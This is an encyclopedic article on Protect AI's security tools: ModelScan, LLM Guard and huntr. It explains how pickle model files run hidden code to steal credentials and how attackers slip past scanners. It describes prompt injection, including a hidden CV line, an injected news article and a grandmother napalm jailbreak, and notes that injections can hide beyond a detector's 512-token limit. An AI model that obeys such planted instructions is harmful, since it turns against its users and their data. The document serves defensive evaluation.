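# Protect AI's open-source security tools: ModelScan, LLM Guard and the huntr bug bounty

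## Protect AI and the security problems it worked on, 2022 to 2025

Protect AI was a Seattle company that sold security software for artificial intelligence and ran three projects that outsiders could use or join for free. ModelScan is a program that searches saved AI models for dangerous code, and anyone can still download it. LLM Guard is a code library that checks the text going into and coming out of a language model. It still installs, but its owners made the code read-only on 9 July 2026, according to Ben's post *LLM Guard Is Archived* for the rival firm Grepture. Huntr paid outside researchers for reporting flaws in AI software. It stopped taking reports on open-source projects on 30 June 2026 and now hosts hacking contests, though one older programme, on model files, is still open.

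LLM Guard and huntr both changed under a new owner. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, bought Protect AI in July 2025.

### Model files that run code

To move a trained model to another machine, developers save it from memory to a file (serialization) and then load it back (deserialization). The file holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In many formats, it can also hold code, which can run when someone loads the file. Pickle, the format that comes with the programming language Python, works this way, and AI developers use it widely.

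Protect AI's *Announcing ModelScan*, from August 2023, uses the example of PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models. When a developer loads a model with one short line of code, any code an attacker has hidden in the file runs immediately. Inspecting the model after it loads doesn't help, because the damage is already done. Protect AI described real attacks in which a few hidden lines copied a user's SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials (in effect, the passwords to the user's servers) and sent them out hidden in a routine lookup of an internet address.

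Protect AI named no victims and had a scanner to promote, but others found the same danger. In early 2025, Russ McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, pointed readers to a report by the security firm ReversingLabs on malicious models at Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. That September, Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) said people who download models from such sites have "little to no protection". Trail of Bits also makes a scanner, so it had an interest in the claim too, though it had no reason to favor Protect AI.

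The risk depends on where the models come from. Protect AI considered it fairly small for an organisation that builds every model in-house and trusts its staff. It is much larger for one that takes models from the web. The company preferred that people use file formats that can't store code at all, and offered ModelScan to those who could not switch.

### Text that steers a language model, or leaks through it

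A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's question and any documents as text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish between them. An attacker can exploit this with prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the model that sorts applications to put that CV first.

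An attacker can inject instructions directly, by typing them into the model's input, or indirectly, by planting them in material that the model will later read. Protect AI (2024) drew this distinction when it bought the maker of LLM Guard, and warned that either method could expose data or distort a decision based on the model's answer.

Private data can also leak without an attacker. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* gives the example of a customer who types a full name and credit card number into a prompt. If the application passes the prompt on unchanged, the outside company that runs the model receives both. A filter can replace them with placeholders before the prompt is sent, then restore the real values in the reply.

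### Flaws in open-source packages

AI developers write only part of the software they run. Much of the rest comes in open-source packages, whose code anyone may read, use and change. When Protect AI launched its version of huntr, it cited figures from the software company Synopsys that nearly 80% of the code in AI and data analysis codebases relied on open-source components, and that more than 40% of those codebases contained high-risk flaws. Protect AI's own researchers had found a high-risk flaw in MLflow, a popular system for managing models, that could have let an attacker take over a company's cloud account and steal its models.

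Maintainers of open-source packages are often volunteers with little time to find such flaws before attackers do. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to look for them. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, with the steps needed to reproduce it. The programme or the package's maintainer then checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is, a process called triage. If the flaw is confirmed, the researcher is paid and the maintainer prepares a fix. The report should stay private until the fix is released, because attackers could use the same steps to exploit the flaw.

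Open-source projects usually need outside money to pay bug bounties. The Node.js project, which maintains a widely used system for running JavaScript, offered rewards from 2016 through a fund that pooled donations. When the fund paused, the project paused its bounties too, because it had no budget of its own for them.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known flaw its own number, so that people can refer to it by a common name. Companies can check their installed packages against the catalogue to see which need an update. Only approved organisations, known as CVE numbering authorities, may assign the numbers. The original huntr was one of them and, according to Protect AI, was the fifth largest in the world in 2022.

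### From start-up to collector of projects

Ian Swanson, Badar Ahmed and Daryan Dehghanpisheh founded Protect AI in 2022. All three came from Amazon's cloud business or Oracle, and Swanson, the chief executive, had already sold one company to American Express and another to Oracle. The start-up launched publicly that November with 15 employees and $13.5 million from investors, GeekWire reported. Swanson argued that ordinary security companies didn't cover machine-learning code and tools because these differ from ordinary software. He admitted that it would be difficult to persuade corporate security chiefs of this when they had already paid for other tools.

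Protect AI's first product, NB Defense, checks Jupyter notebooks for passwords, personal data, restrictive licences and packages with known flaws. Data scientists use these notebooks to combine code, results and notes. Tools already existed to run such checks on ordinary code, but according to Protect AI, they read a notebook as one long data file and reported problems by line number, which was little help to its author. NB Defense showed each problem in the notebook itself.

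Much of what Protect AI added next came through acquisitions. In July 2023 it took over Rebuff, an existing open-source project that tries to detect prompt injection with simple filters, a second language model, a database of past attacks and hidden marker words that reveal a leak. On 3 August it announced ModelScan, which it had developed itself, though it credited Matthieu Maitre's earlier tool PickleScan as a heavy influence.

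Protect AI bought huntr.dev the same month. Adam Nygate had founded the site in 2020 as a bounty programme for open-source software, and Protect AI said it had a following of more than ten thousand researchers. The company narrowed the programme to AI and machine learning because AI packages were getting too little attention from security researchers, and because few researchers had the skills to examine them, so paying for reports would also train people.

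On 5 October 2023, Protect AI presented NB Defense, ModelScan and Rebuff as a set of free tools under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies build the code into their own products. Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023) treated this as the company's move further into open source. It was partly a relaunch, because ModelScan had been open source since its announcement in August, and Rebuff since before Protect AI owned it.

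Protect AI acquired LLM Guard on 31 January 2024 by buying its maker, Laiyer AI, a start-up founded by Neal Swaelens and Oleksandr Yaremchuk. In its announcement, Protect AI reported 13,000 downloads of the LLM Guard library over 30 days. The headline attributed over 2.5 million monthly downloads to the tool, but those were downloads of the small detection models that Laiyer had published on Hugging Face. Those models can also run without LLM Guard, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how many people were installing the tool, although it includes repeat and automated downloads.

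Protect AI bought one more start-up, SydeLabs, in 2024, and raised $60 million that year at a reported valuation of $400 million. By spring 2025 it had about 120 employees in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, GeekWire reported. SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks buys Protect AI for reported $500M+* (2025) puts Protect AI's total funding at $108.5 million.

### Free tools beside paid products

The free projects brought in users and contributors, while Protect AI made its money from products for large organisations. One of these was Guardian, the paid counterpart to ModelScan. Both look for dangerous code in model files. ModelScan checks the files a user gives it, whereas Guardian could enforce a customer's rules on every Hugging Face model before it entered the customer's systems, and keep a record of each scan for auditors.

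The free and paid scanners also differed in quality. Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the description published with the free package, recommends Guardian for its "latest scanners" and its support for more kinds of model. This suggests that paying customers got the newest detection methods, while ModelScan users got them later or not at all. Such an arrangement is common in commercial open source, and Protect AI was open about it, but it means that a clean result from the free scanner may not reflect the best detection the company could offer.

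For language models in use, Protect AI offered LLM Guard as a free tool and Layer as a paid product. When it bought Laiyer, the company already planned to keep LLM Guard free and add a commercial version with more features to its platform. Other paid products had no free counterpart among the three projects. One was Recon, which tests new AI applications for weaknesses, according to Techzine's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI for more than $500 million*.

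Protect AI paid huntr's researchers rather than charging them, and in return it learned of newly found flaws. Some of these went into AI Exploits, a free collection of ready-made attacks that security teams could use to check whether their own copies of MLflow or other AI packages were vulnerable.

### The sale to Palo Alto Networks

Palo Alto Networks announced on 28 April 2025 that it had agreed to buy Protect AI, but did not give a price. Sources told GeekWire that the deal was worth more than $500 million, while SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI* cited an earlier estimate of $650 million to $700 million. Palo Alto Networks later put the total at $634.5 million in its annual report, of which $607.4 million was cash.

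In the same accounts, Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's technology at $70 million and recorded another $515.8 million as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the assets it can identify. It attributed most of the goodwill to the staff and to the expected benefits of combining Protect AI's technology with its own platforms. Large goodwill is normal when a big company buys a young one, but those benefits depended on moving people and technology into Palo Alto Networks' products, which gave the company little financial reason to keep separate free projects going.

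Protect AI's products and staff were meant mainly for Prisma AIRS, a commercial AI security platform that Palo Alto Networks unveiled on the day of the agreement. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said they would speed up its plans for the platform, which was to scan models, assess risks, protect AI applications while they run, and secure AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The purchase closed on 22 July 2025. That day, Palo Alto Networks (2025) added red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) to this list and named Swanson vice president of product for Prisma AIRS. The company did not mention ModelScan, LLM Guard or huntr in either announcement, or make any commitment about open-source work.

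Palo Alto Networks integrated Protect AI quickly, telling investors that Prisma AIRS 2.0, launched in October 2025, completed the company's integration into the platform. Protect AI's *ModelScan* product page was still online in April 2026 and still offered the scanner as open source and free to use, below a banner announcing the company's sale.

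## ModelScan: finding dangerous code in saved models

### What happens when a pickle file loads

A pickle file is a small program, and Python includes a simple virtual machine that runs its instructions one by one. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The machine keeps a stack, a list of values that it adds to and removes from at the top. Most instructions only put a number, some text or a list on the stack. A few instead name a Python function or class, which the machine then imports, or take a function and its arguments off the stack, call the function and put the result back. At the last instruction, the machine returns whatever is on top, which should be the finished model.

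Harmless models need these instructions too. Loading a saved PyTorch model, for example, requires calling functions that rebuild its weight arrays. But pickle will import almost any function on the computer, including those that run system commands.

A harmless example is a file that prints "hello" when loaded. Its first instruction names `system`, a function in Python's `os` module that passes a command to the operating system. The next few put the text `echo hello` on the pile and wrap it as the function's argument. Then a call instruction runs the function, and "hello" appears on the screen. The user asked only to load a model, and Python doesn't warn them that it also ran a command.

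### How ModelScan reads the same file

ModelScan reads the instructions without running them, which is called static scanning. It collects the names that the file would import and checks them against a denylist, a list of forbidden names. Any name not on the list is allowed. Because `system` is on the list, ModelScan would report one issue in the "hello" file, with `system` as the unsafe operator and a severity of Critical, the highest of four levels, above High, Medium and Low.

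McRee got this result in February 2025 with a real model that classifies text by sentiment. ModelScan found no issues in the clean copy. McRee then added a command that displayed the user's Google Cloud credentials. The altered model made its predictions as before, but ModelScan now reported a Critical issue.

ModelScan detects that a file imports `system` but does not check what the file does with it, so the report on the "hello" file would look the same if the command deleted the user's documents. Some functions on the list have legitimate uses, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Protect AI acknowledges that data scientists sometimes put code in a model for convenience. It advises users to ask the model's author about any issue and then use their own judgement.

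Much of this method comes from Maitre's PickleScan. Protect AI made its own copy of the code in April 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, four months before it announced ModelScan. Protect AI's change log shows that Maitre also carried over an improvement from PickleScan to ModelScan in version 0.8.1 (2024).

### Keras, TensorFlow and the formats it skips

ModelScan's main advance on PickleScan was to cover formats other than pickle. One is H5, an older format of the Keras library. Keras builds models out of layers, and a developer can write custom Python code for one, called a Lambda layer. That code is then stored in the saved file. ModelScan flags any Lambda layer it finds but can't tell what the code does, though Protect AI's paid scanner could. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* describes using the paid scanner on a Hugging Face model whose Lambda layer contacted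 a server, downloaded a program and ran it.

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of operations and can't hold arbitrary Python code. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes it as inherently safer than pickle for that reason. But some TensorFlow operations read or write files, and ModelScan looks for these. Its documentation shows a model that uses `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` to copy a user's Amazon credentials elsewhere.

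ModelScan also supports the newer Keras format and several relatives of pickle that libraries such as scikit-learn use. Its list of supported formats omits safetensors and GGUF, which hold data rather than code, and ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. An ONNX model can come with custom operations in separate compiled files, so a format isn't necessarily safe just because ModelScan skips it.

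### From the command line or in an automated build

A user installs ModelScan as a Python package and runs `modelscan -p` followed by the path to a file or folder. Scanning TensorFlow and H5 files requires extra packages. The results appear on the screen or go into a JSON file that other programs can read.

ModelScan also returns a number when it finishes, which lets an automated build decide whether to continue:

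| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The scan finished and found nothing |
| 1 | The scan finished and found at least one issue |
| 2 | The scan failed |
| 3 | ModelScan supports none of the files |
| 4 | The command was wrong or incomplete |

Letting a build continue only on code 0 is safer than stopping it only on code 1, because codes 2 and 3 mean that ModelScan hasn't checked the model. A folder may also contain both files that ModelScan can read and files that it can't, and the `--show-skipped` option lists the ones it skipped.

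Protect AI recommends scanning a model before anyone works with a downloaded copy, after training, and before deployment. The last two scans are meant to catch tampering inside the organisation's own systems.

### What the scans of Hugging Face found

Protect AI ran ModelScan on more than 400,000 Hugging Face models in the months after its release. It found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's own checks had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. The main reason was that Hugging Face used a version of PickleScan, which reads only pickle files.

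Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) reported on 24 January that all 3,354 models "had malicious code". Protect AI claimed only that the models contained functions that can run arbitrary code. Such functions may have a legitimate purpose, and the company did not say how many of the models were attacks. It also had a commercial interest in the figures, which it published on the day it launched Guardian, its paid scanner.

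Guardian grew out of ModelScan (Help Net Security, *Protect AI Guardian scans ML models*). In October 2024, Hugging Face began running Guardian alongside its own scanner on the files in its public repositories (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). Some researchers, including Kellas and colleagues, have mistakenly written that Hugging Face uses ModelScan.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that Guardian had checked 4.47 million model versions by 1 April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Guardian flags code that could run, regardless of its author's intent, so 51,700 is not a count of attacks. By that date, Guardian also drew on more than 200 reports from huntr's researchers about flaws in model file formats.

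Protect AI published Guardian's findings in a free database, Insights DB, which is now on Palo Alto Networks' website. Developers still use many of the models it flags. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the 16,977 models that they found flagged in the database as of January 2026. Of these, 3,757 (22.1%) were referenced in at least one open-source project. In the code they analysed, they found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or cleaned it before use. Some developers may have looked into the warning and judged it a false alarm, but the code would not show this.

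### How much a denylist misses

The main objection to ModelScan is that a denylist can't be complete. Python and its add-on packages contain a huge number of functions, and the scanner misses any dangerous one that isn't on the list. Supporters reply that most attackers use the obvious functions, and that a check that takes so little effort is worth running even if it misses some attacks. McRee, for example, recommends scanning even for people who use PyTorch's safer method of loading models.

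Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 336 pickle models, 252 harmless and 84 malicious. The harmless ones were Hugging Face models from 16 software libraries, each with at least 100 downloads a month. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious ones on Hugging Face with their own scanners, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners.

ModelScan caught 75 of the 84 malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 of the 252 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of malicious models it flagged, was 89%, and its precision, the share of flagged models that were malicious, was 82%. Five of the nine malicious models it missed called functions that weren't on its list.

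Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, report identical counts for a newer version, 0.8.8, so the releases in between seem to have fixed none of these errors. They trace the 16 false alarms to one function, `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name and is routinely used by harmless models. They also find that one of the nine missed files contains no attack, so ModelScan's true score is slightly better.

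These results probably overstate how well ModelScan works. Nearly all the malicious models had already been found by some scanner, and many were demonstrations rather than real attacks. When Ali and Case ran them, 16 only printed text.

The precision figure depends even more on the dataset, because a quarter of its models are malicious, while the share on Hugging Face is tiny. Ali and Case ran ModelScan and three other static scanners on 10,000 models from the site. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, but only eight proved malicious on inspection, so anyone scanning at that scale will spend most of their time on false alarms.

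ModelScan did much worse on a newer set of attacks. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which runs each model in isolation and monitors what it does to the computer. It found 41 malicious models among those uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026. ModelScan caught only 12 of them, while PickleScan caught 23. The comparison is biased against ModelScan because the set includes only models that ModelShield detected, so it omits any attack that only ModelScan could find. Even so, 12 out of 41 is poor for a tool defended as a way to stop common attacks.

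*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness, which is that ModelScan cannot scan some models at all. The paper tested scanners on 1,051 pickle-based models, about a third of them from Kellas and colleagues' collection, and ModelScan could complete a scan of only 79.3%. Among those, it missed 8.4% of the malicious models and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones. These error rates exclude the models it could not scan, so on their own they make ModelScan look more reliable than it is.

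Attackers can also evade scanners. One model that gave its maker remote control of the user's computer was on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads before ModelShield flagged it.

Tests do support the argument that ModelScan is fast. It took about 0.16 seconds per model in Qin and colleagues' test and typically 2.3 seconds in Ali and Case's, compared with 12.3 seconds for ModelShield. So it makes sense as a first check, provided nobody takes "no issues found" to mean that a model is safe.

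### Allowlists and restricted loading

The alternative is an allowlist, which permits only what is on the list. It catches dangerous functions that nobody has thought of, but it also stops harmless models that need something unusual. Trail of Bits' scanner Fickling uses an allowlist, and with its default list it flagged 99.5% of the harmless models in Qin and colleagues' test, so its alarms are nearly useless for telling safe files from dangerous ones.

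PyTorch instead applies an allowlist when it loads a file. Its restricted loader, enabled by the `weights_only` setting, lets a pickle file import only a small set of approved functions and stops with an error if the file tries to import anything else. PyTorch introduced the loader in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. Promptfoo's *Open Sourcing ModelAudit* shows a scanner warning about CVE-2025-32434, a bug that let files bypass the restriction in older versions of PyTorch.

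The bigger problem is compatibility. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 15.4% had at least one model that the restricted loader would block. Some libraries, including the language library flair, switch the protection off so that their models will load, and flair's users may not realise this.

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to reduce this conflict. It reads the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which functions and classes such models need, and lets the file use only those. Preparing this list takes about 14 seconds per library, and loading is hardly slower than usual. In tests, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. It loaded only 15 of 51 image-recognition models from the popular library ultralytics,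 though PyTorch's loader loaded none. PickleBall is a research prototype, and five of the 16 libraries needed small manual changes before it could analyse them.

The table compares these tools on the same 336 models. The figures for PyTorch's loader come from Kellas and colleagues, and the rest come from Ali and Case. ModelAudit, Promptfoo's open-source scanner, covers more than 40 formats.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
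|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scan, denylist | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Static scan, mixed lists | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Static scan, many kinds of check | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist during loading | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield scores low partly because it raises an alarm only when a model does something harmful, and many of these models don't. Ali and Case recommend using it with a static scanner.

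### Safetensors, and what no scanner sees

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 to avoid this problem altogether, using a format that contains no code. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a short JSON header followed by the raw numbers. Loading the file only copies the numbers into memory, so there is no code for an attacker to make the computer run. Many leading language models now come in this format by default.

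The numbers are useless without separate code that defines the model's structure, which usually comes from an established library. But some models come with their own Python code, which users of Hugging Face's Transformers library can allow to run with the `trust_remote_code` setting. A safe weights file doesn't protect them from that code.

Pickle is declining but still in use. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second study's figure excludes older repositories, so the two figures don't directly measure the decline, but they suggest that people publishing new models are choosing other formats.

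None of these defences detects harmful behaviour trained into a model's weights. For example, a model might answer normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, then give a false or dangerous answer. Its file would contain only ordinary numbers and would pass every check described here. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude such backdoors from PickleBall's scope. Guardian can look for some backdoors in a model's structure, meaning the operations it performs, but not in the values of its weights.

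### Is anyone still maintaining it?

Protect AI released ModelScan 0.8.7 on 10 September 2025, under its new owner. Version 0.8.8 followed and was still the latest in May 2026. In March 2026, Protect AI's GitHub page showed ModelScan as public and not archived. It was last updated on 18 February and had 36 open issues and 13 open proposed changes.

People must keep adding newly discovered dangerous functions to ModelScan's denylist, and it is unclear whether anyone at Palo Alto Networks still does this for the free scanner. Frequent releases would be weak evidence of it, because the changes listed for several versions in 2024 were mostly automatic updates to other packages that ModelScan relies on.

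## LLM Guard: checking prompts and outputs, 2023 to 2026

LLM Guard is a Python library that checks the prompts an application sends to a language model and the answers it receives, whereas ModelScan checks a model before anyone uses it. Protect AI's *Changelog* dates the first version of LLM Guard to 7 August 2023, almost six months before Protect AI bought its maker, Laiyer AI. The library examines only text, so it works with any company's language model. It runs on the developer's own machines, so it can check prompts without sending them to another company.

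### One request from start to finish

A developer chooses some scanners and calls the library with the user's prompt. The input scanners run one after another, and each returns the text (which some scanners clean), a pass or fail result, and a risk score. The application then sends the cleaned prompt to the model. Output scanners can check the model's answer in the same way before the user sees it.

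LLM Guard returns scan results but doesn't block anything itself, so the developer's code determines what happens next. *Example*, a tutorial from the monitoring software company Langfuse, builds a storytelling app for children. When a user asks for a story about war crimes, a scanner set to look for violence gives the request a risk score of 1.0. The app refuses anything above 0.4, a limit its developer chose, and asks for another topic. Another developer could log the same result and let the request through.

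### Hiding a name and a card number

John Doe, the customer in Cankurt's example, types the card number 4242-4242-4242-4242. The Anonymize scanner finds the card number by its format and the name with a small model trained to recognise people's names. The scanner replaces the name with `[REDACTED_PERSON_1]` and the card number with a similar placeholder, then saves the originals in a store called the vault.

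The language model receives only the placeholders. If its answer begins "Hello `[REDACTED_PERSON_1]`", the Deanonymize scanner looks up the placeholder in the vault and puts "John Doe" back. Protect AI's *Deanonymize Scanner* describes this step as a simple text replacement, which makes it fast.

The exchange works well when the model doesn't need the hidden value, as in summarising a complaint, but not when the user wants the model to check the card number for a typing error. Anonymize also hides only what it recognises. Protect AI's *Anonymize Scanner* lists support for two languages, English and Chinese, and for only one kind of cryptocurrency wallet address, Bitcoin.

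As Ben points out, the vault exists only inside one running copy of the application. A busy service may run several copies, and a copy that didn't handle the original prompt can't restore the real values unless the developer has the copies share a vault.

### How the other scanners work

Cankurt counts 15 input scanners and 20 output scanners. LLM Guard's README lists one more output scanner, BanCode, which blocks code. Several scanners have both input and output versions. The table groups most of the scanners by method.

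| Method | Input scanners | Output scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns and rules | Secrets, Regex, BanSubstrings, InvisibleText, TokenLimit | Regex, BanSubstrings, JSON, ReadingTime, URLReachability, Deanonymize |
| Trained classifiers | PromptInjection, Toxicity, Gibberish, Language, Code, BanCode, BanCompetitors | Toxicity, Bias, MaliciousURLs, NoRefusal, Gibberish, Language, Code |
| Comparison of meaning | BanTopics | Relevance, FactualConsistency, BanTopics |
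| Patterns and a trained model together | Anonymize | Sensitive |

Secrets looks for passwords and access keys that a user has pasted into a prompt. It uses Yelp's detect-secrets library to find keys in the formats used by services such as Amazon and GitHub. It also looks for strings of characters random enough to be a key in an unknown format. Protect AI's *Secrets Scanner* gives developers three ways to redact a secret: hide part of it, hide all of it, or replace it with a hash, a scrambled code computed from the original.

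The Toxicity scanner uses a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. A list of patterns wouldn't work, because people can be abusive without using any particular word. Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner* sets the default threshold at 0.5 and lets a developer check the text as a whole or sentence by sentence.

Relevance checks whether an answer is related to the question. It turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between the two. The score is their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when vectors *a* and *b* point the same way. Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner* gives the example of a question about mitochondria and an answer about the Eiffel Tower, where the answer fails the check. A wrong answer about mitochondria could easily pass because it would still be on the subject.

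### Delay, memory and gaps in coverage

Each trained model adds a delay. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* and the matching pages for other scanners list average times on an ordinary Amazon server of 213 milliseconds for the injection detector, 177 for Anonymize and 86 for Toxicity. Scanners run one after another, so a prompt that goes through all three takes almost half a second to reach the language model. Converting the scanners' models to the ONNX format cuts this to about 270 milliseconds, and adding a graphics processor cuts it to about 50. These tests used short texts and only five runs each.

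Memory is a smaller problem. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) measured 0.74 gigabytes for the injection detector and 16 gigabytes for Meta's safety model, Llama Guard 2. But a developer who uses several model-based scanners needs enough memory for each model.

LLM Guard checks only the text that a developer passes to it, which is its most easily overlooked drawback. Ben argues that this gets harder to manage as applications add AI agents, which send and receive text in places where no programmer added a check. The point is fair, though Ben has a reason to stress it because Grepture sells a gateway that checks all traffic on its way to the model.

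Langfuse's tutorial hides an instruction to advertise a malicious website in a news article about a motor race, then has the application answer a question about the article. The code gives LLM Guard only the user's question, "Who won the Miami Grand Prix?", so the scanner never checks the article. Langfuse nevertheless concludes that LLM Guard failed to spot the attack. It credits Lakera Guard, a commercial rival, with catching the attack, but the code doesn't send the article to Lakera Guard either.

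### Inside the prompt-injection detector

LLM Guard's early releases used other developers' models to detect prompt injection. Laiyer switched to its own model on 25 November 2023, and Protect AI replaced it with version 2 on 23 April 2024. Both versions are adapted from DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft model that classifies text well and is much smaller than the models behind chatbots.

The detector gives each text a probability of being an injection, and the scanner fails the text if that probability is above a threshold. Protect AI's documentation uses a threshold of 0.5 in its example. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through.

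For version 1, Laiyer combined public datasets into a mix of about 30% injections and 70% ordinary prompts. Some of the injections came from HackAPrompt, a public contest in tricking language models. For version 2, Protect AI assembled more than 300,000 prompts, according to the company's *NEW to LLM Guard*. The company drew on 22 public datasets and added injections based on research papers, security competitions and user reports.

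Protect AI also took most jailbreaks out of the training data because it thought they needed a separate detector. A jailbreak tries to get past the safety rules built into a language model, whereas a prompt injection attacks the application around the model. Leaving most jailbreaks out probably explains another failure in Langfuse's tutorial, where the scanner passed a jailbreak that asked the model to play a dead grandmother who used to recite a recipe for napalm. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the detector doesn't catch jailbreaks.

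The detector's model card, its description page on Hugging Face, lists two other limits. The detector handles only English, and it raises false alarms on system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model.

The detector also reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 400 words of English, and LLM Guard cuts off the rest. An attacker could therefore hide an injection at the end of a long document. Developers can have the scanner check each sentence separately instead, but this takes longer and may miss an attack whose sentences look harmless on their own. Protect AI planned detectors for longer texts, but only for customers of Layer, its paid product.

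### From 99.99% to 36.7%

Laiyer's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* reports that version 1 had 99.99% accuracy, 99.98% precision and 99.97% recall on its evaluation set. Scores this high usually mean that the test examples closely resemble the training examples. When Protect AI later tested version 1 on about 20,000 prompts from datasets not used for training, accuracy fell to 94.8%. Version 2 was only slightly better on the same prompts, with 95.25% accuracy, 91.6% precision and 99.7% recall.

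Version 2 also did well in an early outside test. In June 2024, Lakera, which makes Lakera Guard, gave it a score of 91.6% on a test designed to avoid well-known public datasets. Lakera's own product scored 98.1%. Lakera had no commercial reason to favor Protect AI, so this is decent evidence that version 2 worked on a broad mix of prompts.

A much worse result comes from Storey and McCardle (2026), in *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*. They report that on 116 test prompts published by the AI company deepset, version 2 had 100% precision, 36.7% recall and 67.2% accuracy. They don't give the underlying counts, but these can be worked out:

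- Precision of 100% means no false alarms, so every error was a missed attack.
- Accuracy of 67.2% means that 78 of the 116 answers were right and 38 were wrong, so the detector missed 38 attacks.
- If 38 missed attacks are 63.3% of all the attacks, there were 60, and the detector caught 22.
- The other 56 prompts were harmless, and all of them passed.

The figures are consistent, since 22/60 is 36.7% and (22 + 56)/116 is 67.2%. But 60 attacks are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If they were a random sample of similar attacks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 26% and 49%.

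Storey and McCardle were presenting a rival model, which they made by training version 2 further on 546 other prompts from deepset's collection. Its scores imply that it caught 49 of the 60 attacks, with one false alarm. Because it was trained on the same kind of prompt used in the test, this doesn't show that it would do better on other kinds. But the extra training took less than a minute, which shows how much the choice of training data matters.

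### The trouble with the word "ignore"

Detectors can also fail by blocking harmless requests. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in attacks. They found these words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, had a language model write sentences containing one, two or three of them, and checked the sentences by hand.

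Version 2 correctly passed fewer than 60% of NotInject's harmless prompts. It flagged a question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning in some code, apparently because of the word "ignore". NotInject is deliberately hard, so the rate of false positives should be lower on everyday prompts. Li and Liu were also promoting their own detector. The other three open detectors they tested also scored below 60%, so the problem was not unique to Protect AI's detector.

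The most informative test for current uses is in Zhuowen Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026). Liu ran 15 detectors on the kind of text that AI agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries, bank records and confirmations. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two public sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker present, so every result was harmless and any alarm was false. Liu then planted attacks and measured how many each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless results.

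| Detector | Harmless results flagged at default threshold: AgentDojo | Harmless results flagged at default threshold: τ-bench | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms: AgentDojo | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms: τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI version 1 | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% |
| Protect AI version 2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger size) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
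| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Version 2 would interrupt 69% of AgentDojo's tasks when no attack was under way, if the agent dropped every flagged result. It raised more false alarms than version 1, although Protect AI had presented it as an improvement. PIGuard raised almost as many false alarms as version 2 on AgentDojo. It gave the same scores as Li and Liu's InjecGuard, which was designed to reduce false alarms, on every text that Liu tried.

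Version 2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails in the same study. It seems to handle the format of tool results poorly, as they look little like the prompts it was trained on. Protect AI designed the scanner for user input, which partly excuses this weakness, but its documentation also lists hostile web pages, emails and stored documents among the threats the scanner should guard against.

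Other tests also found that it misses indirect injections, which are attacks planted in outside material. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that version 2 caught only 8% of them and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. A competing detector from deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but was no more useful, because it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

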